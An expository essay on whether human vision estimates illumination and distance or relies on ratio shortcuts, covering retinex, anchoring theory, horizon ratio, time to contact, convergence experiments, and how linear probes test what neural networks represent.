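Suppose a white paper, a dark grey paper and another white paper lie in a row, and the light weakens gradually from 100 units at the left end to 50 at the right. The luminance is 90 at the left end and 45 at the right, so Procedure B would give the right-hand paper a reflectance of 0.45. On a retinex path from left to right, neighbouring points within a paper have ratios such as 0.99, which the threshold turns into 1. The ratio is about 1/3 where the path enters the grey paper and about 3 where it leaves, so the product of the ratios returns to 1 and the two white papers match.

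The reset matters when a path starts on the grey paper. The product begins at 1 and would rise to 3 on the white paper, but the reset puts it back to 1, so the products for later papers are relative to the white one. The idea came from Land's analogue circuit, which behaved this way by accident.

To see whether illumination appears anywhere, take one step of a path. Since luminance is illumination times reflectance,

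L₂ / L₁ = (I₂ / I₁) × (R₂ / R₁).

The threshold removes small ratios on the assumption that they come from the light. The algorithm does not store what it removes, and none of its variables differ between a bright scene and a dim one. The assumption is built into the threshold, much as Orlandi's biases are built into connections between nerve cells. A programmer could, however, multiply the discarded ratios together in a second variable. In the row of papers, their product would be about one half, because the light falls by about half from left to right, and the lightnesses would not change. Gilchrist proposed a similar theory in 1979, in which the visual system classifies each edge as a change of surface or a change of light, then combines each class separately to produce one map of reflectance and one of illumination.

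Land and McCann's own descriptions exclude the second map. They called the illumination "unknowable". McCann defended this claim in a 1973 chapter, reproduced in McCann Imaging's *Retinex*, by arguing that an animal could work out the illumination from the light at its eye only if it already knew the reflectance, and that it has no standard for either. He concluded that it must find reflectance without separating out the illumination. However, the same reasoning seems to make reflectance unknowable too. An animal can avoid this problem by treating the brightest surface as white, but procedure A shows that this assumption yields an illumination as easily as a reflectance.

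McCann later gave up the threshold. He wrote that the original hypothesis, that the model could separate illumination from reflectance, was wrong because illumination in real scenes can have sharp edges and reflectance can change gradually. If the light drops from 100 units to 20 at the edge of a shadow, the ratio of 1/5 is far too large a change for the threshold to remove, and the algorithm assigns the shaded half of a white sheet a reflectance of 0.18. If a sheet fades smoothly from white to grey, the threshold removes the change and the whole sheet comes out white.

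Retinex can also correctly compute the lightness of surfaces that people misjudge. A grey square on a black background looks lighter to most people than an identical square on white, an illusion called simultaneous contrast. As Olkkonen and Ekroll point out, the retinex model doesn't produce this illusion, because it multiplies ratios across the whole scene and so gives the two squares the same value.

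Another demonstration shows a limit that no algorithm could avoid. McCann put differently coloured papers in two boxes and covered each box with a coloured filter, choosing the filters to cancel the differences between the papers. Every point in one box sent the same light to the eye as the matching point in the other, so the papers looked the same. According to *Retinex at 50*, constancy returned when McCann added a white band, which introduced new maxima. Brainard (2002), in *Color Constancy*, concludes from such ambiguity that constancy is possible only within a restricted set of scenes. Computing an illumination value as an intermediate step does not enlarge that set unless the system has further information.

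### Anchoring

Luminance ratios show how surfaces compare, and an anchoring rule assigns one surface a definite shade. In *An anchoring theory of lightness perception* (1999), Gilchrist and his collaborators considered theories that split an image into two maps the best so far, but objected that they had no anchoring rule and could not account for people's errors. Their replacement is built around procedure B, in which the surface with the highest luminance looks white, with a reflectance of about 0.9, and every other surface is assigned a reflectance of 0.9 times the ratio of its luminance to the highest.

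This rule fails at shadows, as Wallach's does, if it is applied once to a whole scene. Anchoring theory therefore applies it within frameworks, which are groups of surfaces that belong together, usually because they share the same light. Anderson and Winawer (2008) explain that frameworks may be adjacent, nested or overlapping, and that a surface in several frameworks gets a weighted average of the values it has in each.

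Suppose white and dark grey papers lie in sunlight of 1,000 units, and an identical pair lies in shadow under 100 units. The luminances are 900 and 300 in the sun and 90 and 30 in the shade. Comparing the shaded grey paper with the white paper beside it gives a reflectance of 0.9 × 30 / 90 = 0.3. Comparing it with the brightest paper in the scene gives 0.9 × 30 / 900 = 0.03. If the local value had a weight of 0.8 and the global value 0.2, their weighted arithmetic mean would be 0.246, so the paper should look slightly too dark. The theory predicts such errors, and people do make them. It also predicts simultaneous contrast. A grey square on black is the brightest surface in its own framework, so its local value is white, which raises its average. The average for a grey square on white isn't raised in this way.

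Two other rules take the theory further from procedure B. One concerns area. When the darker of two regions fills more than half of a framework, enlarging it makes it look lighter. The other, scale normalisation, applies when the reflectances that the first rule assigns cover a range other than 30 to 1. It changes a range of R to

R × (1 + 0.56 × (log 30 − log R)).

The white and dark grey surfaces have a range of 3 to 1. With base-10 logarithms, the rule widens this range to about 4.7 to 1 and lowers the value for the grey surface from 0.3 to 0.19. A procedure that judges reflectance correctly may therefore be a poor model of human vision.

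None of these rules contains a value for illumination. Frameworks often correspond to regions of equal light, but the calculation needs only their boundaries and luminances. The theory did not cover perceived illumination until Gilchrist and Soranzo addressed it. People's judgements of how strongly a scene is lit turned out to follow the highest luminance in most conditions, as lightness does. Gilchrist and Soranzo take this as support for the psychologist Kurt Koffka's 1935 suggestion that lightness and perceived illumination might both be effects of a common cause. On this view, a system could use procedure B to judge shade and separately estimate the illumination for some other purpose. Its judgements of shade would not depend on that estimate.

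A model of the opposite kind reproduces many of the anchoring rules. In 2013 Murray, in *Human lightness perception is guided by simple assumptions about reflectance and lighting*, described a Bayesian model in which a surface of reflectance r has luminance

l = m × r + b.

Here m is the light on the surfaces and b is light added by something like mist. The model finds the most probable values of m and b for all the luminances together, then subtracts b from each luminance and divides by m. Its prior makes reflectances much above 1 very unlikely and small values of b more likely than large ones. The best fit therefore usually gives the highest luminance a reflectance at the top of the range. When Murray gave the model luminances from 5 to 90, and then from 5 to 45, it made the highest one white both times. When the lowest luminance was about half the highest, the model gave the lowest a reflectance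 of 0.16, which is dark grey. This agrees with anchoring theory, in which most scenes contain something that looks white but not necessarily anything that looks black.

Murray's model resembles procedure A and computes lighting values before any reflectance. Procedures A and B are exactly equivalent, but Murray's model and anchoring theory are not, so some scenes could distinguish the model from the theory. But we cannot tell from the evidence for the rules they share whether human vision computes anything like m. Olkkonen and Ekroll report that vision scientists still disagree about whether the visual system estimates reflectance and illumination or relies on shortcuts.

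### Height from the horizon

Distance can drop out of a judgement of size in the same way. Suppose a viewer stands on level ground with her eyes at height h and looks at an object standing on the same ground at distance D. The horizon is level with her eyes. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to the object's base, and γ the angle from the horizon up to its top. If the object's height is H, then

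tan α = h / D and tan γ = (H − h) / D.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes D, and rearranging gives

H = h × (1 + tan γ / tan α).

Psychologists call this relation the horizon ratio. With an eye height of 1.6 metres and an object 2.4 metres high, tan γ is 0.08 and tan α is 0.16 when the object is 10 metres away. At 20 metres they are 0.04 and 0.08. The ratio of tan γ to tan α is 0.5 at both distances, so the computed height is 1.6 × (1 + 0.5), or 2.4 metres, which is correct. If the top of the object is below the horizon, γ is negative. For a child one metre tall and 10 metres away, tan γ is −0.06, the ratio is −0.375, and the computed height is 1.6 × (1 − 0.375), or one metre.

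A camera with a flat vertical sensor could count pixels instead of measuring angles, because lengths above and below the horizon in its image are proportional to the tangents of those angles. Even without a value for eye height, it could find that the object is one and a half eye heights tall.

Another procedure could find the distance first, as h / tan α = 1.6 / 0.16 = 10 metres. It would then multiply 10 by tan γ to find that the object rises 0.8 metres above eye level, and add 1.6. The two procedures are algebraically equivalent, so both give the wrong height when the object isn't resting on the ground. Suppose a box 2 metres high hangs with its base 0.4 metres above the ground, 10 metres away. Now tan α is 0.12 and tan γ is 0.08, and the horizon ratio gives a height of about 2.67 metres. The procedure that finds the distance first puts the box 13.3 metres away and gets the same wrong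 height. Both also fail on sloping ground or with the wrong eye height. If the viewer stands on a platform 0.4 metres high and the calculation still uses 1.6 metres, both give a height of 1.92 metres for the object that is 2.4 metres high.

### Time to contact

A person catching a ball needs to know when it will arrive. If a ball of width S is at distance D and approaches at a constant speed v, its visual angle in radians is approximately θ = S / D when the angle is small. As D shrinks, the angle grows at the rate S × v / D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

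θ / (rate of growth of θ) = D / v,

which is the time until the ball arrives. The ratio, often called tau, requires neither the ball's size nor its distance or speed. A ball 0.2 metres wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres a second has a visual angle of 0.02 radians, which grows by 0.01 radians a second. The ratio gives two seconds. A car two metres wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second has an angle of 0.05 growing by 0.025 a second, which also gives two seconds.

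Unlike the angle α in the horizon ratio, which gives the distance once eye height is known, the ball's visual angle and its growth do not determine distance. A system that computed distance as an intermediate step would need further information, such as the ball's size, but that information could be wrong without affecting the predicted arrival time. If the system took the ball to be 0.4 metres wide, it would place it 20 metres away and give it a speed of 10 metres a second, but would still predict arrival in two seconds. Correct timing therefore does not show that the system estimates distance, or that any such estimate is accurate.

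The ratio gives the wrong arrival time when the speed changes. If the ball gains 5 metres a second every second, it arrives after about 1.2 seconds, but the ratio still gives two. The ratio can also give an arrival time for something that isn't approaching. A stationary balloon 0.2 metres wide that swells by 0.1 metres a second has a ratio of two seconds at any distance. A system that also measured distance, for instance by comparing the views of two eyes, could find that the balloon's distance was constant and predict no collision. An experiment could tell these two systems apart because, unlike procedures A and B, they give different answers.

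## Experiments on whether human vision estimates illumination and distance

No experiment on people's judgements could tell procedures A and B apart, because the two agree on every scene, including scenes they both get wrong. But theories of human vision usually include more than the claim that vision estimates the illumination, such as a claim about which feature of the image the estimate comes from, or that the estimate is the illumination people see. Experimenters can test these further claims using scenes where people's judgements would depend on whether the claims are true.

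Ordinary scenes are poor tests of whether vision estimates illumination. When the light in a room doubles, the average luminance, the highest luminance and the luminance of an object's surroundings also double, and a system could use any of them to correct for the change. To separate these quantities from the illumination, the experimenter has to change the surfaces along with the light. Suppose a scene's surfaces have an average reflectance of 0.6 under 100 units of light, so the average luminance is 60. If the experimenter doubles the light and substitutes surfaces with an average reflectance of 0.3, the average luminance is still 60. A system that relied on average luminance would respond as if the light had not changed.

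Kraft and Brainard (1999), in *Mechanisms of color constancy under nearly natural viewing*, tested whether colour constancy could be explained by vision adapting to a surface's immediate surroundings, to the average of the image or to its most intense region. Observers looked into a chamber of real objects and adjusted a test patch until it looked grey, while a hidden projector controlled the patch's colour independently of the light in the chamber. Changing the scene moved constancy between 11 and 83 per cent, where 100 per cent is perfect. Constancy therefore depends heavily on what else is in view, which would be true both of a system that estimates the light and of one that compares surfaces.

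### Matching the illumination, then the lightness

Rutherford and Brainard (2002), in *Lightness Constancy*, tested the claim that vision works out a surface's lightness from an estimate of the illumination, and that this estimate is the illumination the observer sees. Observers viewing two chambers first adjusted the light in one until it seemed to match the light in the other. They then adjusted a test patch in one chamber until it looked the same shade as a patch in the other.

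If the hypothesis is right, the two patches should then have the same luminance. Suppose an observer sees both chambers as lit by 100 units and both patches as having a reflectance of 0.4. Each patch must be sending 40 units to the eye. This prediction holds even if the observer's estimates are wrong. If one chamber really has 130 units of light and she sees 100 in both, equal lightness still requires equal luminance, because she divides each patch's luminance by the same estimate of illumination.

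The patches did not have equal luminances. In a second experiment, changing the immediate surround of a patch altered its lightness but not the perceived illumination. This also contradicts the hypothesis, under which a patch should keep its lightness if its luminance and the perceived illumination of the chamber stay the same.

These results also count against some theories in which vision does not use an estimate. Suppose lightness and perceived illumination both depend on the highest luminance but not on each other, as Koffka's idea of a common cause would allow. An observer would then match the chambers by giving them the same highest luminance, and match the patches by giving them the same ratio to that luminance. The patches would again have equal luminances.

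Gilchrist and Soranzo, who favour Koffka's view, acknowledge the challenge and suggest an explanation. The chambers were miniature rooms containing objects such as egg cartons, painted in light greys in one room and dark greys in the other. Light reflects back and forth inside a hollow, more so when the surfaces are pale, so hollows give some information about the actual reflectance of their surfaces. The brightest surface in the dark room might therefore not have looked white, and observers would not have matched the rooms for highest luminance. This could explain how observers matched the rooms, but it doesn't explain the results for the patches, because Koffka's principle requires equal luminances whenever an observer sees equal illumination and equal lightness, however the observer arrives at them.

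In seven experiments with flat patterns of grey, each with fifteen new observers, Gilchrist and Soranzo found that perceived illumination usually follows the highest luminance. The observers looked down a tunnel at two windows and turned a knob until both seemed equally lit. In the first experiment, one window contained shades from white to black and the other only shades from white to mid-grey. White in the first window had a luminance of 35 candelas per square metre. If observers matched the highest luminance, they would set white in the second window to 35 as well, and if they matched the average, they would set it to about 16. The observers set it close to 35.

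A later experiment complicates this result. One window contained a small grey area on white, and the other a small white area on the same grey. Observers had to make the light in the mostly grey window about three and a half times as strong before the two windows seemed equally lit. The large grey area also looked about three and a half times as reflective as the small one. The result for the grey fits Koffka's principle, which predicts that a surface of the same luminance will look paler if the light on it seems weaker. But the white looked almost the same in both windows. If observers had divided its luminance by the illumination they saw, it would have looked about three and a half times as reflective in the mostly grey window, far beyond white. Gilchrist and Soranzo accept that the principle fails for the lighter region. The discrepancy may be smaller than it seems, because observers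 chose shades from a chart that stops at white, so they could not have reported anything lighter.

### The light that people's matches imply

Much of the evidence for estimation comes from people's mistakes. A viewer who uses the wrong value for the illumination will misjudge surfaces in a particular pattern, and a theorist can calculate which wrong value would produce that pattern. *Surface Color Perception and Equivalent Illumination Models* (Brainard and Maloney, 2011) discusses models of this kind, which assume that the viewer calculates reflectance correctly but from a value for the illumination that may be wrong.

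One such model concerns surfaces that turn relative to a lamp. Ripamonti and colleagues (2004), in *Measurements of the effect of surface slant on perceived lightness*, asked observers to match a slanted grey object to one of 36 grey samples. Turning the object changes its luminance. If φ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp, and F is the strength of the diffuse light relative to the lamp's direct light, then the luminance of a matt surface is proportional to

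R × (cos φ + F).

An observer who knew φ and F could divide the luminance by the expression in brackets and recover the reflectance up to a constant factor. The model assumes that observers do this, but with their own values for the lamp's direction and for F.

Suppose F is 0.4. For a surface that faces the lamp, cos φ is 1 and the bracket is 1.4. When the surface turns 60 degrees away, cos φ is 0.5 and the bracket is 0.9, so the luminance falls by 36 per cent. An observer with the correct values divides 1.4 by 1.4 and 0.9 by 0.9, and sees no change of shade. Another observer knows where the lamp is but treats the diffuse light as much stronger, with F equal to 2. She divides 1.4 by 3 and 0.9 by 2.5, which gives about 0.47 and 0.36. The surface seems to her to lose about 23 per cent of its reflectance as it turns, so her constancy is partial, as it is for most people.

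In *An Equivalent Illuminant Model for the Effect of Surface Slant*, Bloj, Ripamonti and colleagues (2004) fitted the two values separately for each observer. Some observers' matches nearly followed luminance, and others came close to constancy. On a scale from 0 for luminance matching to 1 for perfect constancy, the average was 0.57. The model described most of this range well. When the experimenters moved the lamp from left to right, the direction implied by the matches shifted by 51 degrees on average. Fitting the same equation to the objects' actual luminances gave a shift of 55 degrees.

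This is good evidence that something in the visual system varies with the lamp's position, but weaker evidence that it is an estimate of the lamp's direction, because moving the lamp also changes the luminances of the other surfaces in the chamber. Bloj and colleagues adopted the estimation framework to describe a wide range of data and did not set out to test it against its rivals.

More recent models allow for more complicated lighting or specify what the estimate might be based on. In *A Bayesian model of lightness perception that incorporates spatial variation*, Allred and Brainard (2013) let the estimated illumination vary across a scene. A model in *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions* (2021) uses 60 surfaces to estimate the colour and strength of the light, comparing their colours and luminances with the highest luminances that any surface could produce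 under each of 11,457 candidate lights. Only four people took part in each of the accompanying experiments, and half of the eight participants were authors.

In 2018 Gilchrist tested the idea that vision estimates the direction and strength of a lamp against the idea that it compares only surfaces under the same light. The two ideas often predict the same result. In one of his earlier demonstrations, for example, an observer looked from a dim room through a doorway into a bright one. A white paper looked white when it seemed to be in the doorway next to a black paper, and dark grey when it seemed to be on the far wall next to another white paper. Vision might have estimated that the far wall was more strongly lit, or it might have compared the paper with the brighter surfaces near it.

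In the 2018 experiments, Gilchrist built a three-dimensional scene in which the two ideas conflict. Turning the target surface should make it look darker if vision estimates the lighting, and lighter if vision compares only equally lit surfaces. To use invented numbers, suppose the target's luminance stays at 30 when it seems to turn towards the lamp. If the estimated light on it rises from 100 to 150 units, its estimated reflectance falls from 0.3 to 0.2. But the turn also changes which surfaces face the same way as the target and so share its light. If the brightest of these surfaces has a luminance of 90 before the turn and the brightest after it has a luminance of 45, procedure B gives a rise in reflectance from 0.3 to 0.6.

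The results clearly favoured comparison. Gilchrist then removed the cast shadows, the shading on the objects themselves and the glossy highlights, which were supposed to reveal the lamp's direction. The results did not change, which is strong evidence against a theory in which those cues determine lightness. A theorist could still say that vision estimates the light on each group of surfaces from the brightest surface in the group, but that is procedure A, which would agree with comparison in every case.

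### Estimates that nobody sees

Defenders of estimation can reply to Rutherford and Brainard that the visual system may use an implicit estimate that never becomes part of experience, rather than the illumination people see. Rutherford and Brainard allow for this, since they call the hypothesis they refuted one version among others. Gilchrist and Soranzo also describe the estimates in equivalent illumination models as implicit. Researchers study the two kinds of estimate with different methods. *Illumination discrimination in the absence of a fixed surface-reflectance layout* (2018) distinguishes experiments that ask people about the illumination from experiments that infer how vision represents it from judgements of something else.

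The distinction is reasonable, because two ways of asking about a colour can give different results. Brenner, Granzier and Smeets (2011), in *Color naming reveals our ability to distinguish between a colored background*, showed people coloured patches on coloured surfaces. The surroundings influenced how people named the patches' colours more when the simulated light differed than when the simulated surface behind the patch differed. When people matched the colours, this difference appeared only if the matching display encouraged them to match the right contrast. Brenner and colleagues suggest that naming reveals how people interpret the surface, while matching can reveal the colour they sense. An influence of illumination could therefore appear in one kind of response but not another.

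But once the estimate is implicit, it is less clear what would refute the hypothesis. Judgments of a single surface could not. If the luminance is 40, a defender can say that the observer's implicit estimate of the illumination was 80 if she judges the reflectance to be 0.5, or 50 if she judges it to be 0.8.

Several surfaces under one light can test whether an observer uses an estimate of the illumination. Suppose the observer judges the surface with a luminance of 40 to have a reflectance of 0.5, and a second surface with a luminance of 20 to have a reflectance of 0.4. The first judgement requires an illumination estimate of 80 and the second an estimate of 50, so no single estimate explains both. Changing the surround of a patch creates a similar difficulty, because the patch's lightness changes although the light does not. A defender could allow the estimate to vary from place to place,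 as it does in Allred and Brainard's model. This may be correct, since real illumination also varies, but each added free parameter makes a good fit less informative, and a model with a separate illumination for every surface would fit any set of judgements. The fit to slanted surfaces is informative because two values and a scaling factor had to account for all of an observer's matches.

An implicit estimate is therefore testable if the theorist says in advance how it depends on the scene and which judgements it has to explain. An estimate that passes this test may still be only a rescaled luminance, like the intermediate value in procedure A.

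### Apparent size and apparent distance

The hypothesis about distance has a similar form. The size–distance invariance hypothesis applies the geometry of visual angle to appearances. If S′ is the size an object seems to have, D′ the distance it seems to be at and θ its visual angle, then

S′ = 2D′ tan(θ/2).

If two objects have the same visual angle, the ratio of their apparent sizes should therefore equal the ratio of their apparent distances.

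The moon is a well-known counterexample. Its visual angle is about half a degree wherever it is in the sky, but it looks larger near the horizon than overhead. If it looks 50% larger, it should also look 50% farther away, yet many people say the horizon moon looks nearer. Psychologists use the term "size–distance paradox" for cases where something looks both larger and nearer at the same visual angle.

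The usual defence distinguishes the distance vision registers from the distance people report. On this account, vision registers the horizon moon as farther away and makes it look larger as a result. The viewer then notices how large it looks and concludes that it must be near. This defence parallels the reply about implicit illumination and has the same weakness, because the only evidence for the registered distance is the apparent size it is supposed to explain. The defence would be stronger if researchers knew which cue set the registered distance and could change only that cue.

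### Whether the angle of the eyes gives distance

Convergence, or vergence, is a promising cue for this purpose. The two eyes turn inwards to look at a near object, and the angle depends on how near it is. If h is half the separation of the eyes and φ is the angle through which each eye turns, an object straight ahead is at a distance of

D = h / tan φ.

For eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, φ is 7.4 degrees for an object 25 centimetres away, 3.7 degrees at 50 centimetres and 1.9 degrees at a metre. Most distance cues do not determine distance in this way.

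Many psychologists think that vision uses convergence to judge size, and the Taylor illusion is one of their main pieces of evidence. In complete darkness, a person who has an afterimage of her own hand moves the hand towards or away from her face. The afterimage seems to change size, although its size on the retina stays the same. *Does vision extract absolute distance from vergence?* (Linton, 2020) cites several studies that attribute the illusion entirely or mainly to convergence. But the person also knows where she is moving her hand.

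Linton (2021), in *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?*, tried to change convergence without observers knowing that the distance was changing. According to *The Riemannian Geometry Theory of Visually-Guided Movement Accounts for Afterimage Illusions* (2022), the observers saw a target with a visual angle of 3 degrees, which grew or shrank by up to 20 per cent over five seconds while their eyes had to converge as if it were moving from 50 centimetres away to 25. If vision scaled size fully by convergence, halving the distance should have halved the apparent size, so even a target whose angle grew by 20 per cent should have seemed to shrink to about 60 per cent of its original size. Linton found no evidence that convergence affected perceived size. He concedes that he cannot definitively rule out other interpretations, and the majority view persists. *Developmental Trajectories of Size Constancy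 as Implicitly Examined by Simple Reaction Times* (2021) notes Linton's challenge but describes the evidence for an effect at near distances as plentiful.

*A Bayesian model of distance perception from ocular convergence* (Scarfe and Hibbard, 2025) describes a widely cited experiment in which Viguier and colleagues asked observers to place a point of light at the distance of a target they had seen five seconds earlier. The observers were accurate for near targets but placed the light increasingly short of farther ones, although eye tracking showed that they had aimed their eyes correctly. Linton suspects that cues other than convergence explain all such results. When he changed convergence slowly, observers' estimates of distance did not follow it. Their estimates were not random either, so they must have relied on something else, and Scarfe and Hibbard find this puzzling.

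Other experiments infer the distance from judgements of shape. The images in the two eyes differ slightly, and vision needs a distance to convert this difference into depth, because the same difference corresponds to more depth farther away. In a study by Johnston, observers judged whether half-cylinders had a circular cross-section. At distances under about 80 centimetres, a half-cylinder had to be squashed in depth to look circular, and beyond that it had to be stretched. Observers would judge this way if they overestimated near distances and underestimated far ones. The inferred distance is the counterpart of an equivalent illuminant. Scarfe and Hibbard point out that the inference assumes observers had no other cues to shape or distance, which is difficult to ensure.

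Scarfe and Hibbard propose an explanation for the underestimates that Viguier and colleagues found. Any measurement of the eyes' angle contains random error, or noise, and equal errors in the angle produce unequal errors in distance. At one metre, an angle that is 0.79 degrees too small gives a distance of about 174 centimetres, while one that is 0.79 degrees too large gives about 70. In their Bayesian model, the probabilities of the possible distances therefore form a lopsided curve with a long tail towards greater distances. An observer who chose the peak of this curve would underestimate distance, as people do, whereas choosing the average would overestimate it and choosing the median would give almost no error. With noise of 0.79 degrees, which is comparable to what other researchers have measured, the model fits the data closely.

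The position of the peak depends on a factor of h / (h² + D²), which enters when Scarfe and Hibbard convert probabilities of angles into probabilities of distances. Without this factor, the most probable distance would be the one that corresponds to the measured angle, and the model would predict no underestimate. Scarfe and Hibbard say that their model favours no distance in advance. But they also calculate how often each distance would have to occur for all angles of the eyes to be equally common, and the result has the same form as the factor. The factor could therefore represent an expectation that all angles are equally likely, which would be an expectation about a proximal quantity, the angle of the eyes, rather than about distance. Scarfe and Hibbard say that vision might have expectations about convergence instead of, or in addition to, distance.

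They do not claim to have settled whether people can judge distance from convergence. They also set aside the possibility that observers estimate distance correctly but misreport it, because they think researchers currently cannot tell a wrong estimate from a wrong report of a correct one. For example, people tend to shift their answers towards the middle of the available range, which could make accurate estimates look biased.

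Even a clear effect of convergence on apparent size would not show that vision estimates distance. Substituting h / tan φ for the distance in the formula for size gives

S = 2h × tan(θ/2) / tan φ.

For a mug 10 centimetres tall and 50 centimetres away, tan(θ/2) is 0.1 and tan φ is 0.065. With h equal to 3.25 centimetres, the formula gives 6.5 × 0.1 / 0.065, or 10 centimetres. A system could calculate this height from the two angles without calculating the distance. If an experimenter altered the convergence, its answers would change in the same way as those of a system that found the distance first.

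## What can be read from an internal state

An experimenter who can look inside a system can study its internal variables as well as its answers. At minimum, she could look for a variable that meets the first of the five conditions by carrying information about distance or illumination.

### Information as statistical dependence

A variable carries information about a property if the two are statistically dependent, meaning that learning the variable's value can change the probabilities of the property's possible values. Suppose that one of the earlier white and black papers, with reflectances of 0.80 and 0.04, lies under either 50 or 1,000 units of light, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The luminance is 2 for black paper in weak light, 800 for white paper in strong light, and 40 in the other two cases. A luminance of 800 therefore shows that the light is strong, and 2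 shows that it is weak, while 40 leaves strong and weak light equally likely.

Information theory measures this dependence in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, or in this case about whether the light is weak or strong. Learning the luminance removes all that uncertainty half the time and none the other half, so on average the luminance carries half a bit of information about the illumination. By the same calculation, it carries half a bit about the paper, so we cannot use the amount of information to say that the luminance represents one and not the other.

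Most states carry information about many things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that fires when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Its firing carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a detail of some visual texture. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited she is. Dependence also runs in both directions, so if it were enough for representation, causes would represent their effects as much as the reverse.

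The amount of information also depends on which situations the experimenter considers. If the light in the example were always 1,000 units, the luminance would identify the paper exactly but carry no information about the light, because the light would never vary. A claim that a state carries information about illumination is therefore partly a claim about the set of scenes considered.

Dependence also doesn't explain error. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left of an object that is really on the right. Her visual states depend on the object's position as strongly as anyone else's, so a measure of information can't identify her mistake. This is one reason the philosopher Jacqueline Harding treats information as only one of three criteria for representation, alongside use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

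### Information that a system could use

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things researchers may mean when they call a state a representation: that the state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that the information is in a usable format, and that the system uses it.

A state can carry information that isn't useful, isn't easy to extract, or isn't used by the rest of the system. A rat looking for food in a maze may have states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. This information doesn't help the rat find its way, although it would become useful if the rat started looking for a place to climb out. The signals leaving the eye carry information about what object is in view, which is useful for many purposes but takes a great deal of further processing to extract. Similarly, an encrypted file contains the original text only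 for somebody who can decrypt it. And a state might contain useful information in a convenient format while nothing else in the system responds to it.

Later stages of vision can make information about a scene easier to use by changing its format. Processing the eye's signals cannot add information about the scene, and usually loses some. If carrying information were all that mattered, those signals would therefore represent the scene at least as well as any later state computed from them alone.

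Baker and colleagues use these distinctions to define three levels of representation. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and often both. At Level 3, the state must also affect what the system does. Researchers usually test this by intervening on the state and observing the result.

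The levels are not ranked, because different research needs different ones. An engineer who wants to reuse part of a network for a new task may only need to know that the right information is available there. But a theorist who explains lightness constancy by saying that vision estimates the illumination is making a Level 3 claim, because the estimate is supposed to contribute to the judgement of shade. Evidence at the first two levels could support her claim but would not establish it.

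Researchers may have a stronger notion of representation in mind than their published evidence supports. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level of representation they had in mind and which they used in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications than the one they had in mind, and none used a higher one. The poll was informal, but the same gap often leads to overstatement in work on artificial networks.

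### How a probe works

Most evidence about information inside artificial networks comes from probes. A probe is a simple model that an experimenter trains to read a property from a network's internal activity. To probe for distance, for example, she collects images in which she knows how far away some object is. She shows them to the network, keeping its connections fixed, and records the activity of every unit in one layer. She then trains the probe to estimate the distance from some of these recordings and tests it on the rest.

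A linear probe predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activities. If h₁ to hₙ are the activities of the n units in the layer, the predicted distance is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b to make the errors as small as possible. For a quantity such as distance, a common score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

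An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than giving the average distance for every image. For a property with separate categories, such as the colour of a car, the score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

Researchers take success with a linear probe as evidence of a usable format because a weighted sum is easy to compute. A single unit in the next layer could compute one, and a nerve cell could roughly do the same. Baker and colleagues point out that nerve cells can perform more complicated operations, but their connections are sparse, so a cell may not receive all the signals that a probe combines.

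A more powerful probe creates a different problem, because it can compute a quantity that the layer doesn't contain. Suppose a layer contains only the luminances of the patches in a scene. A probe with many units of its own could learn to find the highest luminance and divide it by 0.9. It would give the correct illumination for every scene containing a white surface, but it would have carried out the first step of procedure A itself. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the layer contained an estimate of the light. Even a linear probe could do fairly well by adding up the luminances, because their total usually rises with the light.

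Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) likens them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### Checking the probe

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring a probe's ability with a control task, which keeps the same inputs but gives them arbitrary labels. They worked with language, where a typical probe identifies a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to construct the control. The experimenter assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text to match, so every "walk" might be labelled an adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so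 a probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe identified the real parts of speech with 94.28 per cent accuracy and scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 19.80 percentage points. Much of its success on the real task might have come from learning which label goes with which word, so its accuracy alone is not strong evidence that the network had encoded grammar.

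However, the same paper's other tests suggested that this probe was more selective than its rivals, although it looked the least selective on the control task. The random labels in the control task depend on which word is present. A language network's activity normally carries that information, although the task is based on the assumption that it does not. A high control score may therefore partly reflect what is in the network, which makes low selectivity hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of linear probes with small neural networks is easier to interpret. On parts of speech, the linear probes were more selective at similar accuracy, which supports the usual preference for them.

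A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the success and failure labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they must have detected more than position.

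An experimenter could test a probe for illumination in the same way, by shuffling the illumination labels among images with the same highest luminance. If the probe did no better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, it would have detected nothing about the light beyond the highest luminance.

Another remedy is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random connections. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, did this with DINOv3, a vision network that learns from images without human labels. They generated cartoon scenes of four people and two animals and trained linear probes to find the sideways position and depth of each. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. But the probes had a setting that discourages large weights, which especially handicapped the untrained network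 because its activity varied less. When the researchers tuned this setting, the untrained network's score rose to 0.66.

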